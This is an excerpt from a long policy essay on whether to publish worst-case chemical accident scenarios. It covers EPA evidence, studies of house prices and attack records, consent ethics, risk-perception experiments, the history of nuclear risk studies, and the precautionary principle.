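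EPA tried to isolate the effect of bad publicity. It calculated that seven companies the press had repeatedly named among the country's worst polluters cut their emissions by 65 to 95 per cent between 1990 and 1996, compared with a general trend of 43 per cent. It also paired nine heavily criticised factories with similar ones in the same regions that had escaped criticism, and found that only the criticised factories reduced their emissions.

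EPA called this an informal assessment, and one obvious weakness is that journalists picked companies at the top of the list. Those companies had the most to cut, and their emissions were likely to fall back after an unusually bad year. The paired factories do not solve this problem if they started with lower emissions. A trial in Indonesia, in which the government published grades for factories' water pollution, is somewhat more persuasive because pollution in the pilot group fell so quickly, by more than 40 per cent within 18 months.

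EPA also examined sudden releases, which are more relevant to this question. In Massachusetts, Connecticut, Virginia and New Jersey, reported releases of hazardous substances from fixed sites fell by 60 per cent from their peak in 1992. Oil spills and transport accidents, which disclosure laws covered much less, showed no clear trend.

This is the best comparison in the assessment because oil and transport serve as a rough control group. But starting from the peak year exaggerates any fall, and a federal worker-safety standard for chemical processes took effect over the same period. A bigger problem for EPA is that the yearly number of serious accidents stayed about the same from 1994 to 1999 in the seven industries that reported the most accidents in their risk management plans. The releases that disappeared may have been mostly small.

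Rare disasters are harder still to study. Suppose that each of the 11,500 or so plants now under the rule had a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that killed many neighbours. At that invented rate, there would be 1.15 such disasters per decade on average, and a 32 per cent chance of a decade with none. If disclosure halved the risk at every plant, that chance would rise to 56 per cent. Whether a disaster happened in a given decade would therefore be only weak evidence of whether disclosure had worked.

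Emissions are much easier to manage, because a factory produces them all the time and can see within a year whether they have fallen. Repairing a leaking valve lowers a factory's reported emissions but not its worst-case distance, because the scenario assumes that the tank fails anyway. The distance shrinks only if the factory holds a smaller quantity, adds a passive safeguard or switches to a different chemical. Any effect of publishing worst-case scenarios should therefore show up first in what plants store.

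### Plants that gave up the hazard

Some plants changed what they stored, and the clearest evidence comes from Delaware and Nevada, which already had their own accident-prevention laws. Plants there filed reports with the state, but people could see them only on request, and few asked. When the federal rule then required a plan that would become public, a number of plants changed chemicals or cut their stocks to avoid filing one. EPA argues that cost is unlikely to explain these changes, since the state rules were similar and the plants had probably already paid for most of what the federal rule required.

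That argument is sound up to a point, and the prospect of publicity may be enough on its own to remove a hazard. But a plant that stores less of a chemical without using less of it will need more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto roads and railways.

Plants may respond just as strongly for reasons other than publicity, as New Jersey shows. More than two-thirds of the plants that first registered under the state's law later changed chemicals or cut their stocks to escape it. Fear of public attention can hardly explain this, because fewer than ten people or organisations had asked the programme for information since it began in 1988. The law also charged plants between $10,000 and $100,000 a year, and such a fee may well do more than publicity to reduce dangerous stocks.

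The Blue Plains wastewater works in Washington, D.C., used chlorine and sulphur dioxide, both toxic gases. Its managers had chosen to describe their accident scenarios in the public summary of their plan. In late 1999 the Washington Post used this information in a series of articles about safety at the works, which also described the gases' health effects and apparent problems with the safeguards. The water authority and the mayor immediately promised to fix the problems. By April 2000, according to EPA, the authority planned to replace the chlorine a year and a half earlier than it had intended.

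Disclosure helped here by speeding up a change that the authority had already decided to make. It also depended on a large newspaper, which most towns near a chlorine tank do not have. In Northfield, Minnesota, a trade union and two citizens' groups used safety and emissions data to bargain with a manufacturer, Sheldahl. The company agreed to phase out methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, in favour of a non-toxic substitute. The union had a place in negotiations with the company, which few neighbours of a chemical plant can count on.

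Union Carbide's sister plant to Bhopal, at Institute, West Virginia, still held large stocks of MIC years after residents began to hear about worst cases. In 1994 chemical companies in the surrounding Kanawha Valley set up booths in a shopping centre and explained what their chemicals could do in an accident. Residents formed groups, some of which urged companies to use less toxic substances, while others helped distribute instructions for sheltering indoors. Bayer CropScience, a later owner of the plant, stopped making MIC there only in 2011, after an explosion in 2008 killed two workers. The timing suggests that the explosion mattered more than the scenarios, although people who had known the worst case for years may have added to the pressure to stop.

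Disclosure also tends to come late. Neighbours usually see a worst-case scenario only when the plant is already running and changing the process would be expensive. Inherently safer technology removes or shrinks a hazard instead of guarding against it. In its 2026 proposal, EPA cites a 2012 National Research Council study of MIC at the Institute plant for the point that such technology is best adopted early in the design of a process.

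### Who reads the information, and what changes when they do

EPA's argument also requires that people find the information, and few look for it on paper. About 560,000 sites had to give lists of their hazardous chemicals to local emergency planning committees, which received about 3,500 requests a year to see them, or one for every 160 sites. The Right-to-Know Network, a website that carried the raw figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, drew 240,000 searches a year. Scorecard, a site from the campaign group Environmental Defense, drew about 600,000 page views a month. It ranked factories against one another and explained the health effects of what they released.

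These figures count different things (requests, searches and page views), so they can't be used to compare exactly how much people used each source. EPA made a fairer comparison by counting visitors, and found that Scorecard had at least 250 times as many visitors a year as the committees had requests. The difference would still be large if that estimate were several times too high.

Public meetings worked little better than disclosure on paper. A California agency held seven meetings about its scenarios, advertised each one twice in the local newspaper and mailed 500 to 1,000 invitations to nearby homes. On average, two to five people came. A similar meeting in Henderson, Nevada, drew 500 people, but the town had had two major accidents in 11 years.

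Local officials could have passed the information on, but many did not want to obtain it. The 1999 law punished only deliberate release of the restricted sections, with criminal penalties of up to $1 million, but EPA found that officials feared breaking it by accident.

House prices are a better test of whether news about a plant reaches the people around it, because buyers who learn of a danger should offer less. Binsbergen and co-authors studied well-publicised decisions in the United States to reclassify certain industrial chemicals as causing cancer. They compared the prices of homes near plants that had emitted the chemicals with those of homes farther away, before and after the news. Prices within three miles fell by 1 to 2 per cent relative to the others, and by more in places with a stronger media presence. The decisions did not depend on anything the plants had done, so this is good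 evidence that information alone can change what buyers will pay.

Accidents have a similar effect. Guignet, Jenkins and colleagues (2023) compared changes in home prices near and far from plant accidents across the United States. When an accident had direct effects outside the plant's grounds, homes within 5.75 kilometres lost 2 to 3 per cent of their value, and the loss lasted at least 15 years. *Toxins Property Value Impact* (2025), a fact sheet from the environmental justice group DSCEJ, gives a loss of 5 to 8 per cent, or $12,000 to $20,000 a home, based on the same team's earlier work in three states. Buyers who already fully understood the danger would presumably have reacted less. But buyers also learn from an accident that things go wrong at that particular plant, which a worst-case scenario doesn't show.

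The closest test of disclosure itself found no effect. *Chemical Hazardous Sites and Residential Prices* (Wisinger, 2014) studied Lubbock, Texas, where EPA had listed some hazardous sites on the Internet but not others. Homes near hazardous sites were cheaper, but listed sites lowered prices no more than unlisted ones. Local people may already have known about the sites, or buyers may not have looked at the list. The study covers only one city, and the listed and unlisted sites may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits with the near-empty meetings in California. People change their behaviour when news reaches them, but may change it very little when they have to look the information up.

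A fall in house prices does not make anyone safer, either. It mainly hurts whoever owns the home when the news comes out.

Accident counts would be a more direct measure, but they are hard to interpret because Congress restricted every plant's scenarios at the same time. According to EPA, 801 plants had at least one reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, and 757 did between 2014 and 2023. Both ten-year totals are lower than the 1,086 plants that reported accidents in the five years to mid-1999. The worst-case figures were kept in reading rooms during this improvement.

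The comparison is rough, since the number of regulated plants fell from about 15,000 to 11,500 and some early reports covered releases too minor to require reporting. The prevention programmes the same rule made compulsory in 1999 could explain much of the improvement. Calculating a worst case could too, since the result may have alarmed some managers whether or not anyone else saw it. Still, the figures show that accidents can become rarer without easy public access to the scenarios.

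In 2026 EPA still relied on its own assessment from 2000 when it wrote that disclosure would probably prevent accidents. It had newer evidence for a different benefit, preparing the public for emergencies. A 2025 research review found that any public education before an emergency improved people's knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training led to a greater response.

### What the record of attacks can and cannot settle

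*Analysis of physical and cyber security-related events* (Casson Moreno, Reniers and colleagues, 2018) covers 300 deliberate acts against chemical sites, pipelines and related industries worldwide between 1970 and 2017, including theft, vandalism and computer intrusion as well as terrorism. These acts killed 913 people, 85 per cent of them at oil and gas pipelines. Two attempted fuel thefts in Nigeria in 2006 caused more than 500 of the pipeline deaths. Only seven of the events at chemical and petrochemical sites killed anyone.

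The researchers did not test whether public information had helped the attackers, and the locations of the events they listed are weak evidence either way. Europe, where people living near dangerous sites can learn more about them, accounts for 44 per cent of the events and the Americas for 26 per cent, but the data came from European and American databases with different reporting rules. Casson Moreno and colleagues attribute part of the rise in recorded events after 1998 to a European law that made companies report major accidents.

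Iaiani, Casson Moreno and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of events involving the intentional release of hazardous substances*, examined attacks on the same industries in more depth and found that insiders, who do not need a public website to learn what a plant holds, were responsible for several of the successful ones. EPA cites the study's count of 84 incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. It adds that, excluding transport and pipelines, the researchers' database contains no terrorist event at a North American process plant after the 1970s. EPA also says it knows of no new data linking the disclosure of sensitive information from the plans to more crime or more deliberate releases.

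Supporters of secrecy can reply that the collection of worst-case scenarios has never been freely available online, so the absence of attacks may show that the restrictions work. It may also show that few people have ever wanted to attack a chemical plant, and the long quiet period before 1999 slightly favours that explanation. But there was no easy way to search thousands of plants in those years either, and a list of completed attacks can miss foiled plots like the two the Department of Justice knew about.

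EDGI (2026), a network of researchers who monitor federal environmental data, objects that the Department of Justice's assessment is more than 25 years old and that accidents happen more often than attacks. Both points are true, but one attack might do more harm than many accidents, because an attacker could choose a plant in a crowded area, while accidents happen wherever something fails.

The strongest evidence for openness concerns less sensitive facts. EPA says the Toxics Release Inventory has shown that the government can publish information about factories and their chemicals without increasing security risks. That experience supports putting the names of plants and their chemicals online and makes EPA's plan to remove the map from its own website harder to justify. It does not show whether publishing the distances and population figures is safe, and the Department of Justice thought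 those would help an attacker most.

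## Should the public's knowledge of the worst case decide whether a technology is adopted?

There is a strong moral argument that companies owe their neighbours the truth about what an accident could do, even if disclosure never makes a plant safer. It is much harder to justify letting the worst case decide whether to adopt a technology, because the worst case doesn't account for how likely the accident is or how dangerous the alternatives are. Experiments also suggest that people who picture a frightening outcome pay less attention to how likely it is, although the best-known experiments were small.

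### Why people might have to consent to a technology

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however much the operation would help. Medicine adopted this rule to protect patients' autonomy. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) examines proposals to extend it to technology, so that a company or government could expose people to a new danger only if those people understood it and agreed to it.

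Mike Martin, a philosopher, and Roland Schinzinger, an engineer, made a well-known case for the extension in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983). They regard engineering as an experiment on society, because engineers never know in advance everything a technology will do and learn the rest by watching it in use. The people who live with the technology are therefore like research subjects, they argue, and should have the same right to hear about the dangers and to refuse. Bhopal fits this description well, since chemists learned of one of MIC's dangerous reactions only from the disaster.

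The comparison with medicine also explains why people should hear about the worst case in particular. A patient would expect to hear about a one in a thousand chance of dying during surgery, because some patients would refuse the operation for that reason alone. But a surgeon who mentioned the possibility of death and withheld the odds would not have informed the patient properly. The argument from consent therefore supports disclosing the worst case along with whatever anyone knows about its probability, and admitting when nobody knows.

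The American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who applied the argument to nuclear waste, described a difficulty she called the consent dilemma. People with education, money and other places to live are best able to give free and informed consent to a dangerous site, but they are also the least likely to give it. Those who do agree often have few alternatives. The squatters at Bhopal, for example, would still have had nowhere else to live if they had been told the worst case.

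The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a person's right not to be exposed to risk by others, rather than from an agreement. He holds that this right normally applies, but that people may be exposed to risk as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly all of them gain from being able to drive. A pesticide factory is a harder case because it mostly benefits distant farmers.

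### What if one person says no?

In medicine, the rule of informed consent gives a single non-expert a veto, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out. This is tolerable because refusing an operation mainly affects the patient. With the same veto, someone who refused to live near a waterworks that stores chlorine would be deciding for everyone who drinks the water.

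Such refusals would not be unusual either. The ethylene oxide tank from the earlier example had about 41,000 people in its worst-case circle. If each independently had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree would be less than 2 per cent. A rule of unanimous consent would therefore forbid almost any large hazardous facility near a town, including many that nearly everyone wants.

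Hansson thinks that medical consent is the wrong model for groups for this reason and two others. Nobody can say exactly who an engineering project will affect, so nobody knows whom to ask. Consent also comes too late, because people can only accept or reject a finished proposal when they could have helped develop better ones. Neighbours at Bhopal could have asked for smaller tanks at the design stage, but a yes-or-no vote on the finished factory would not have given them that choice.

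Defenders of consent have replied that consent can be collective. Martin and Schinzinger would accept the agreement of a body that represents people with similar interests and similar exposure to the danger. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel adds that people should be able to influence a technological experiment while it runs, and to stop it.

Finnish law gives municipalities a veto over any nuclear facility on their land. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 to accept the country's store for spent nuclear fuel. The United States gave Nevada a weaker veto over a similar store at Yucca Mountain. The governor used it in 2002 and Congress overrode it within months, but the site still holds no waste. Overriding a refusal may achieve less than it seems if people can obstruct the project for decades anyway.

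Collective consent only partly solves the problem, because a majority in a town can outvote the few families who live next to the hazardous site. Someone must also decide where the voting district ends, and enlarging the district shifts the veto from the people in most danger to the people who mostly benefit.

Another reply is to pay the people who bear the danger. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this in 1993 in a Swiss village that was a candidate site for nuclear waste. They found that 51 per cent of residents would accept the waste, but support fell to 25 per cent when they added an offer of several thousand francs a year for each resident. Some residents may have seen the money as a bribe, or concluded that the danger must be greater than they had thought. Compensation may work better when residents ask for it than when a developer offers it first.

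A fair procedure can also give people a reason to accept a result they voted against. It would have to consider other sites and technologies, and avoid sending every hazard to the same poor district. This standard is reasonable, but it replaces the patient's right to refuse with a right to take part. People still need to know the worst case to take part, but they would weigh it alongside other considerations.

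### Do worst cases mislead people?

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that people feeling strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. If he is right, disclosing a worst-case scenario could make the public's view of a technology less accurate.

His clearest evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imagined experiment that had some chance of a bad result. When the bad result was a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance. When it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half for a shock that was 99 times as likely.

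Sunstein then tested a more realistic danger by asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half read about a risk of one in a million and half about one in 100,000. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read a gruesome description of the disease eating away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, repeated the experiment with 67 law students at Harvard. The table gives the average answers.

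| Students | Description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 times |
| Chicago | Gruesome | $133 | $241 | 1.8 times |
| Harvard | Plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 times |
| Harvard | Gruesome | $212 | $250 | 1.2 times |

Standard economic theory predicts about a tenfold increase in every row. No row came close, and probability had a weaker effect with the gruesome description at both universities. At Chicago, however, the difference between the two descriptions was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. The Harvard result is clearer, but it comes from groups of 13 to 20 students.

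The design may also make the students look somewhat less rational than they were. They chose from a list of amounts that ended at "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $200 to remove the smaller risk could not offer ten times as much to remove the larger one. This limit matters most for the students given the gruesome description, because they offered more to remove the smaller risk. It cannot be the whole explanation, since the average for the larger risk was only $250.

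A more serious reason for caution is that another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's findings did not replicate. They reported that people preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50 when the chance of getting either was 1 per cent, but preferred the money when either was certain. The share choosing the kiss fell by half. When Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 2*, with 7,218 people instead of 40, the share choosing the kiss rose slightly under certainty, from 47 to 51 per cent. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online register of replications, records no other attempt to repeat the paper's experiments.

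Klein and colleagues did not repeat the electric shock experiment, and fear may work differently from desire. Zeckhauser and Sunstein tried a variation on it, asking Harvard students how much money they would want to accept a shock. Students facing a certain shock did not ask for significantly more than those facing a 1 per cent chance. But some groups had only about a dozen members, and a few students named enormous sums, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

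Worst cases often reach the public alongside more reassuring estimates. The economist Kip Viscusi, who has studied how people respond to such conflicting information, mentions an example in *Smoking status and public responses to ambiguous scientific risk evidence*. A British scientist expected the human form of mad cow disease to kill between 500 and 500,000 people. A government that announced only the higher figure would have caused great alarm, yet the disease has so far killed fewer than 200 people in Britain.

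For *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) recruited 646 adults at a shopping centre in North Carolina and asked them to imagine moving to an area where pollution caused nerve disease and two studies disagreed about how often. Each person then named a precisely known risk that would be just as bad. When the studies gave 110 and 240 cases per million, the median answer was 180, close to the midpoint of 175. But 13 of the 58 people in this group chose 240, giving the lower estimate no weight.

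The order of the studies mattered too. When other participants read the higher figure first, only one of 29 settled on it, and the average answer was 170 instead of 191. Most people were therefore not alarmists, but a sizeable minority took the worst figure at face value when they read it last, and a minority of that size could easily decide the outcome of a town meeting.

Viscusi (1997), in *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, found a stronger effect when the conflicting estimates came from government and industry. People learned from the information fairly sensibly in many respects, but gave "inordinate weight" to the higher estimate, whichever side it came from. Some suspicion of the lower figure would be reasonable if it always came from the polluter, but it is harder to justify when the polluter gives the higher one.

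### Could the public's fear be reasonable?

The psychologist Paul Slovic replies that ordinary people judge risk by more than the expected number of deaths. In surveys that he and his colleagues carried out in the 1970s, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the students and League members also thought that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They were worried about how many people it could kill in a bad year.

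Slovic found that people judge a danger more severely if they dread it, cannot control it or did not choose it, or if it falls on some people while others benefit. He calls for experts and the public to respect each other's "insights and intelligence". On this view, someone can accept the risk of driving but reject a smaller risk from a reactor without miscalculating.

Sunstein accepts that some of these features matter, especially unfairness and unusual suffering. But he thinks neglect of probability explains much of the disagreement between experts and the public. He describes an experiment by the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman and his colleagues that offers some support to both men. People read about a danger from either nuclear waste or radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. They felt more threatened by the waste even when the risk was identical,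 and the difference was about as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater.

Slovic could fairly answer that a company imposes nuclear waste on people, while nobody is to blame for radon. But people also reacted to the waste in the same way whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in a million. A danger that is ten times as likely is worse no matter who is to blame, and none of the features on Slovic's list explains why people should ignore that difference.

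Fear of a technology can also distort what people think of its benefits. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021), a replication of an earlier experiment, reports that people who learn a technology is riskier also judge it less useful. A worst-case scenario contains no information about usefulness, so a town that hears only the scenario may underrate what it would lose by refusing the technology.

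### Does it help to add the probability?

Publishing the probability beside the worst case may not be enough to help people judge the risk. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested how people respond to such probabilities, using descriptions of serious accidents at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein's account, people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. Each person saw only one of these figures and had little idea whether it was large or small. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich comparisons with other risks, such as the risk of dying in a car accident, before they can tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one.

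Risk comparisons only partly offset people's anger. In Sandman's experiment, information about normal levels of risk roughly halved the effect of outrage, from the equivalent of a 4,000-fold increase in risk to a 2,000-fold one. The researchers had more hope for comparisons from a trusted, neutral source that also told people at what level they should act, though few chemical companies would qualify as such a source.

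A small probability can also lead people to dismiss a danger. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90 per cent of people told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million, said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, the chance is about one in 80. Whoever chooses the period over which a risk is stated therefore has a good deal of influence over how the public reacts, even if every number is correct.

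Companies can also treat an unlikely disaster as if it could not happen to them, and *High Stakes Decision Making* gives the chemical industry before Bhopal as an example. Publishing a worst case is a reasonable way to correct that error, even if it makes some people too afraid.

Careful wording may also be lost as people repeat it. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills gave people balanced information about dreaded and less dreaded topics and had each person pass it on to the next. The messages became more negative with retelling, especially on the dreaded topics, and showing people the original text again did not correct this.

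People might worry less as they become familiar with a risk. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, surveyed Americans about traces of medicines in drinking water and told them that scientists did not know whether the traces were harmful. Households would pay an average of $157 a year to remove them. If avoiding a death is worth $10 million, that spending would make sense only if the traces killed about 5,000 Americans a year, far more than any evidence suggests. Between May 2008 and October 2009, as the number of national news stories about the traces rose from 109 to 296, fewer people were willing to pay the higher amounts.

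Viscusi and colleagues suggest that the coverage made the danger seem less novel and put it in perspective. But the financial crisis happened between the earlier and later surveys, and people who had lost money would also have become less willing to spend $200 a year on cleaner water. The estimate of 5,000 deaths is also somewhat unfair to the public, because people might pay to avoid nonfatal illnesses. Still, nonfatal illness alone seems unlikely to account for a sum that large.

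### Nuclear power with and without the odds

The American government published a worst case for nuclear power before the country had built many reactors. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, released a study known as WASH-740. The study considered a hypothetical accident at a reactor 30 miles from a city of a million people, in which half the radioactive products in the core escaped into the air. WASH-740 estimated that in the worst conditions this would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage.

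The study also gave experts' estimates of the chance of a major release, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. Even if every release killed 3,400 people, the expected toll would be between 0.034 and 0.0000034 deaths a year for each reactor. The upper figure is 10,000 times the lower one, so readers could learn little more from the estimates than that the experts thought a disaster very unlikely.

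Congress responded to the danger by limiting how much anyone would have to pay for an accident. Power companies and manufacturers would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers offered only $60 million of cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, the government added $500 million and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the damage in the worst case. Unless a later Congress chose to help them, people near a reactor would bear most of the financial losses from a catastrophe, and nobody had asked for their consent.

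By the mid-1960s companies were planning much larger reactors, and the commission asked scientists to update the 1957 study. Their drafts put the worst case at up to 45,000 deaths. The commission never published the update, and in 1965 its chairman told Congress only that the damage would be no less than the 1957 study had estimated and might be substantially greater. The papers came out in 1973, after opponents of nuclear power demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act. They showed that officials had worried about how the public would react, and opponents then used the secrecy as an argument against the industry. Officials who hide a worst case to prevent fear risk people later discovering both the danger and the concealment.

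The government's next study, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), focused on the probability of accidents. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, completed it in 1975. For each way an accident could begin, such as a broken pipe, the team estimated how likely each safeguard was to work, then multiplied the probabilities along every path the accident could take. The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It also estimated that most meltdowns would kill few people, and that an accident that quickly killed 3,300 would happen about once in a billion years of operation.

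The summary of these results made nuclear power look extraordinarily safe. It compared the chance of a deadly reactor accident with that of a deadly meteorite strike, counting only early deaths. According to the body of the report, the worst accident could also cause 1,500 fatal cancers a year for decades. The choice of period also greatly affected how large the risk seemed. One meltdown per reactor every 20,000 years sounds remote, but at that rate 100 reactors running for 40 years would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one.

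Multiplying the probabilities was also a problem because one cause can disable several safeguards at once, as later happened at Bhopal. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that served many of the plant's safety systems. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised Rasmussen's method but could not tell whether his probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure only that he had greatly understated how uncertain they were. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall estimate of risk as reliable.

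Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of less than 1,000 years, so Rasmussen's estimate implied a chance of less than 5 per cent that a meltdown would have happened by then. One accident does not prove the estimate wrong, and his team had correctly identified small leaks and operators' errors as important dangers, but people should not have relied on the exact figure.

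Zeckhauser and Sunstein treat the aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident as a clear overreaction. A presidential commission expected the radiation to cause less than one case of cancer, yet they say public alarm stopped new nuclear construction for 30 years. They add that the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more harm. Their comparison of the fuels is persuasive, but they overstate the accident's effect. Reactor orders had collapsed several years earlier as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

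### What Austrians knew when they voted

On 5 November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to start a nuclear power station that the government had finished building at Zwentendorf, on the Danube north-west of Vienna. Opponents won with 50.5 per cent of the vote, a margin of fewer than 30,000, on a turnout of 64 per cent. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the next month, and Zwentendorf never opened.

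Voters had heard a lot about the dangers. From 1976 the government organised public debates in which experts argued for and against nuclear power, covering accidents, radiation, waste and Austria's need for electricity. Opponents stressed the risk of earthquakes and the lack of a permanent site for the waste. On the ballot, voters decided only whether a law passed by parliament in June to allow the plant to start should take effect. The ballot paper included no description of the worst case or its probability.

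The referendum is therefore poor evidence of how people vote when they know the worst case. Its result is also hard to separate from party politics. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed, and his party won the next election with a larger majority.

The government's willingness to be overruled by its citizens was impressive, but it held the vote too late, after spending the money to build the plant. To replace the electricity, utilities built a coal-fired station at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres away. Sunstein points out in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that countries that give up nuclear power are likely to burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A fair ballot would have presented the reactor's worst case alongside the ordinary harm from its replacement.

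### The rule that made agencies describe the worst case

American law once required officials to consider the worst case before certain decisions. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects they carry out or approve, and publish the findings. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, added a rule for cases where important facts were missing. An agency had to obtain the facts unless doing so was impossible or far too expensive. Then it had to describe the worst case, indicate how likely it was, and weigh the need for the project against the risk.

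The rule required officials to describe the worst case, but they could still approve the project. Courts enforced the requirement. In 1983 a federal appeals court told the Army Corps of Engineers to consider what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, Texas, where the Corps had approved plans for an oil port. The Corps had considered such a spill too unlikely to analyse.

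Agencies complained that they could always imagine something worse, and the council withdrew the rule in 1986. Its replacement still covered low-probability catastrophes, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the change reflected a belief that people overreact to worst cases, and they find it reasonable, at least at first glance, for dangers that good evidence shows to be tiny. They say environmental groups had wanted the old rule partly because a vivid worst case would alarm the public.

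The new test works less well for an unfamiliar technology, because there may be no credible evidence about how it could fail. The old rule applied in exactly that situation. Under the new test, an agency that did no research could have less to disclose.

The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989, in a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State's Methow Valley. Local groups argued that the Forest Service should have analysed the worst that could happen to a large herd of mule deer. The justices unanimously held that the act had never required a worst-case analysis and that the council was free to drop its own rule. They also confirmed that the act allows an agency to make an unwise decision as long as it is an informed one.

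In February 2025, on President Trump's instructions, the council announced that it would remove all its regulations under the act, including the 1986 version, and the removal took effect that April. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail an environmental study needs. The act still requires agencies to describe the reasonably foreseeable effects of a major project, and each agency has its own procedures for doing so. An agency may still choose to analyse an unlikely catastrophe, but no government-wide regulation now sets out when it must do so.

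## What does precaution require when nobody knows the odds?

Officials who know the worst case still have to decide what to do, and the precautionary principle is meant to guide them even when nobody has shown that the danger is likely. Nobody can follow its most demanding versions literally, because refusing a technology is dangerous too. Under a narrower version that stands up better to criticism, officials should avoid the worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, the worst case is unacceptable, and they would lose little by avoiding it. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the technologies people argue about usually offer large benefits.

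### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle grew partly out of regret over regulating hazards too slowly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease until it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

The weak version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments endorsed it in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. The strong version holds that nobody should adopt a technology until its supporters have shown that it is safe. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists came close to this version in the 1998 Wingspread statement, which places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein traces the strong version back to the United Nations'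 1982 World Charter for Nature.

Each text combines a harm threshold, an evidence threshold and a required response.

| Text | How bad the harm must be | How much evidence it takes | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Potential adverse effects | Nobody fully understands the effects | The activity should not proceed |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Governments may not use the lack of certainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
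| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if science has not fully established the causes | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |

The evidence threshold is the hardest to set. The philosopher David Resnik proposes taking reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible, and he distinguishes plausible from probable. At Bhopal, a violent reaction between water and MIC was plausible because the company's manuals described it, even though nobody could say how likely it was in a full tank.

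Sunstein considers the weak version sensible but trivial, since everyone already takes precautions against dangers that are far from certain. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees. He thinks the weak version limits how officials may decide, because it rules out any method that leads them to do nothing whenever they lack firm probabilities. The history of asbestos supports him, since action would have come earlier if everyone had already been following the principle.

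### One gamble under several rules

Suppose adopting a new technology is worth +100 if all goes well and −10,000 if it causes a disaster, while refusing it is worth 0. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who follows it refuses the technology, however unlikely the disaster is, because 0 is better than −10,000.

If the chance of disaster is p, the expected value of adopting is 100 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p, or 100 − 10,100p. This falls to zero when p is 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent.

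| Chance of disaster | Expected value of adopting | Choice by expected value | Choice by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | +99.99 | Adopt | Refuse |
| 0.1 per cent | +89.9 | Adopt | Refuse |
| 0.5 per cent | +49.5 | Adopt | Refuse |
| 1 per cent | −1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5 per cent | −405 | Refuse | Refuse |

Maximin also ignores how much people stand to gain. If success were worth +10,000 instead of +100, the break-even chance of disaster would rise from 1 to 50 per cent, but a follower of maximin would still refuse.

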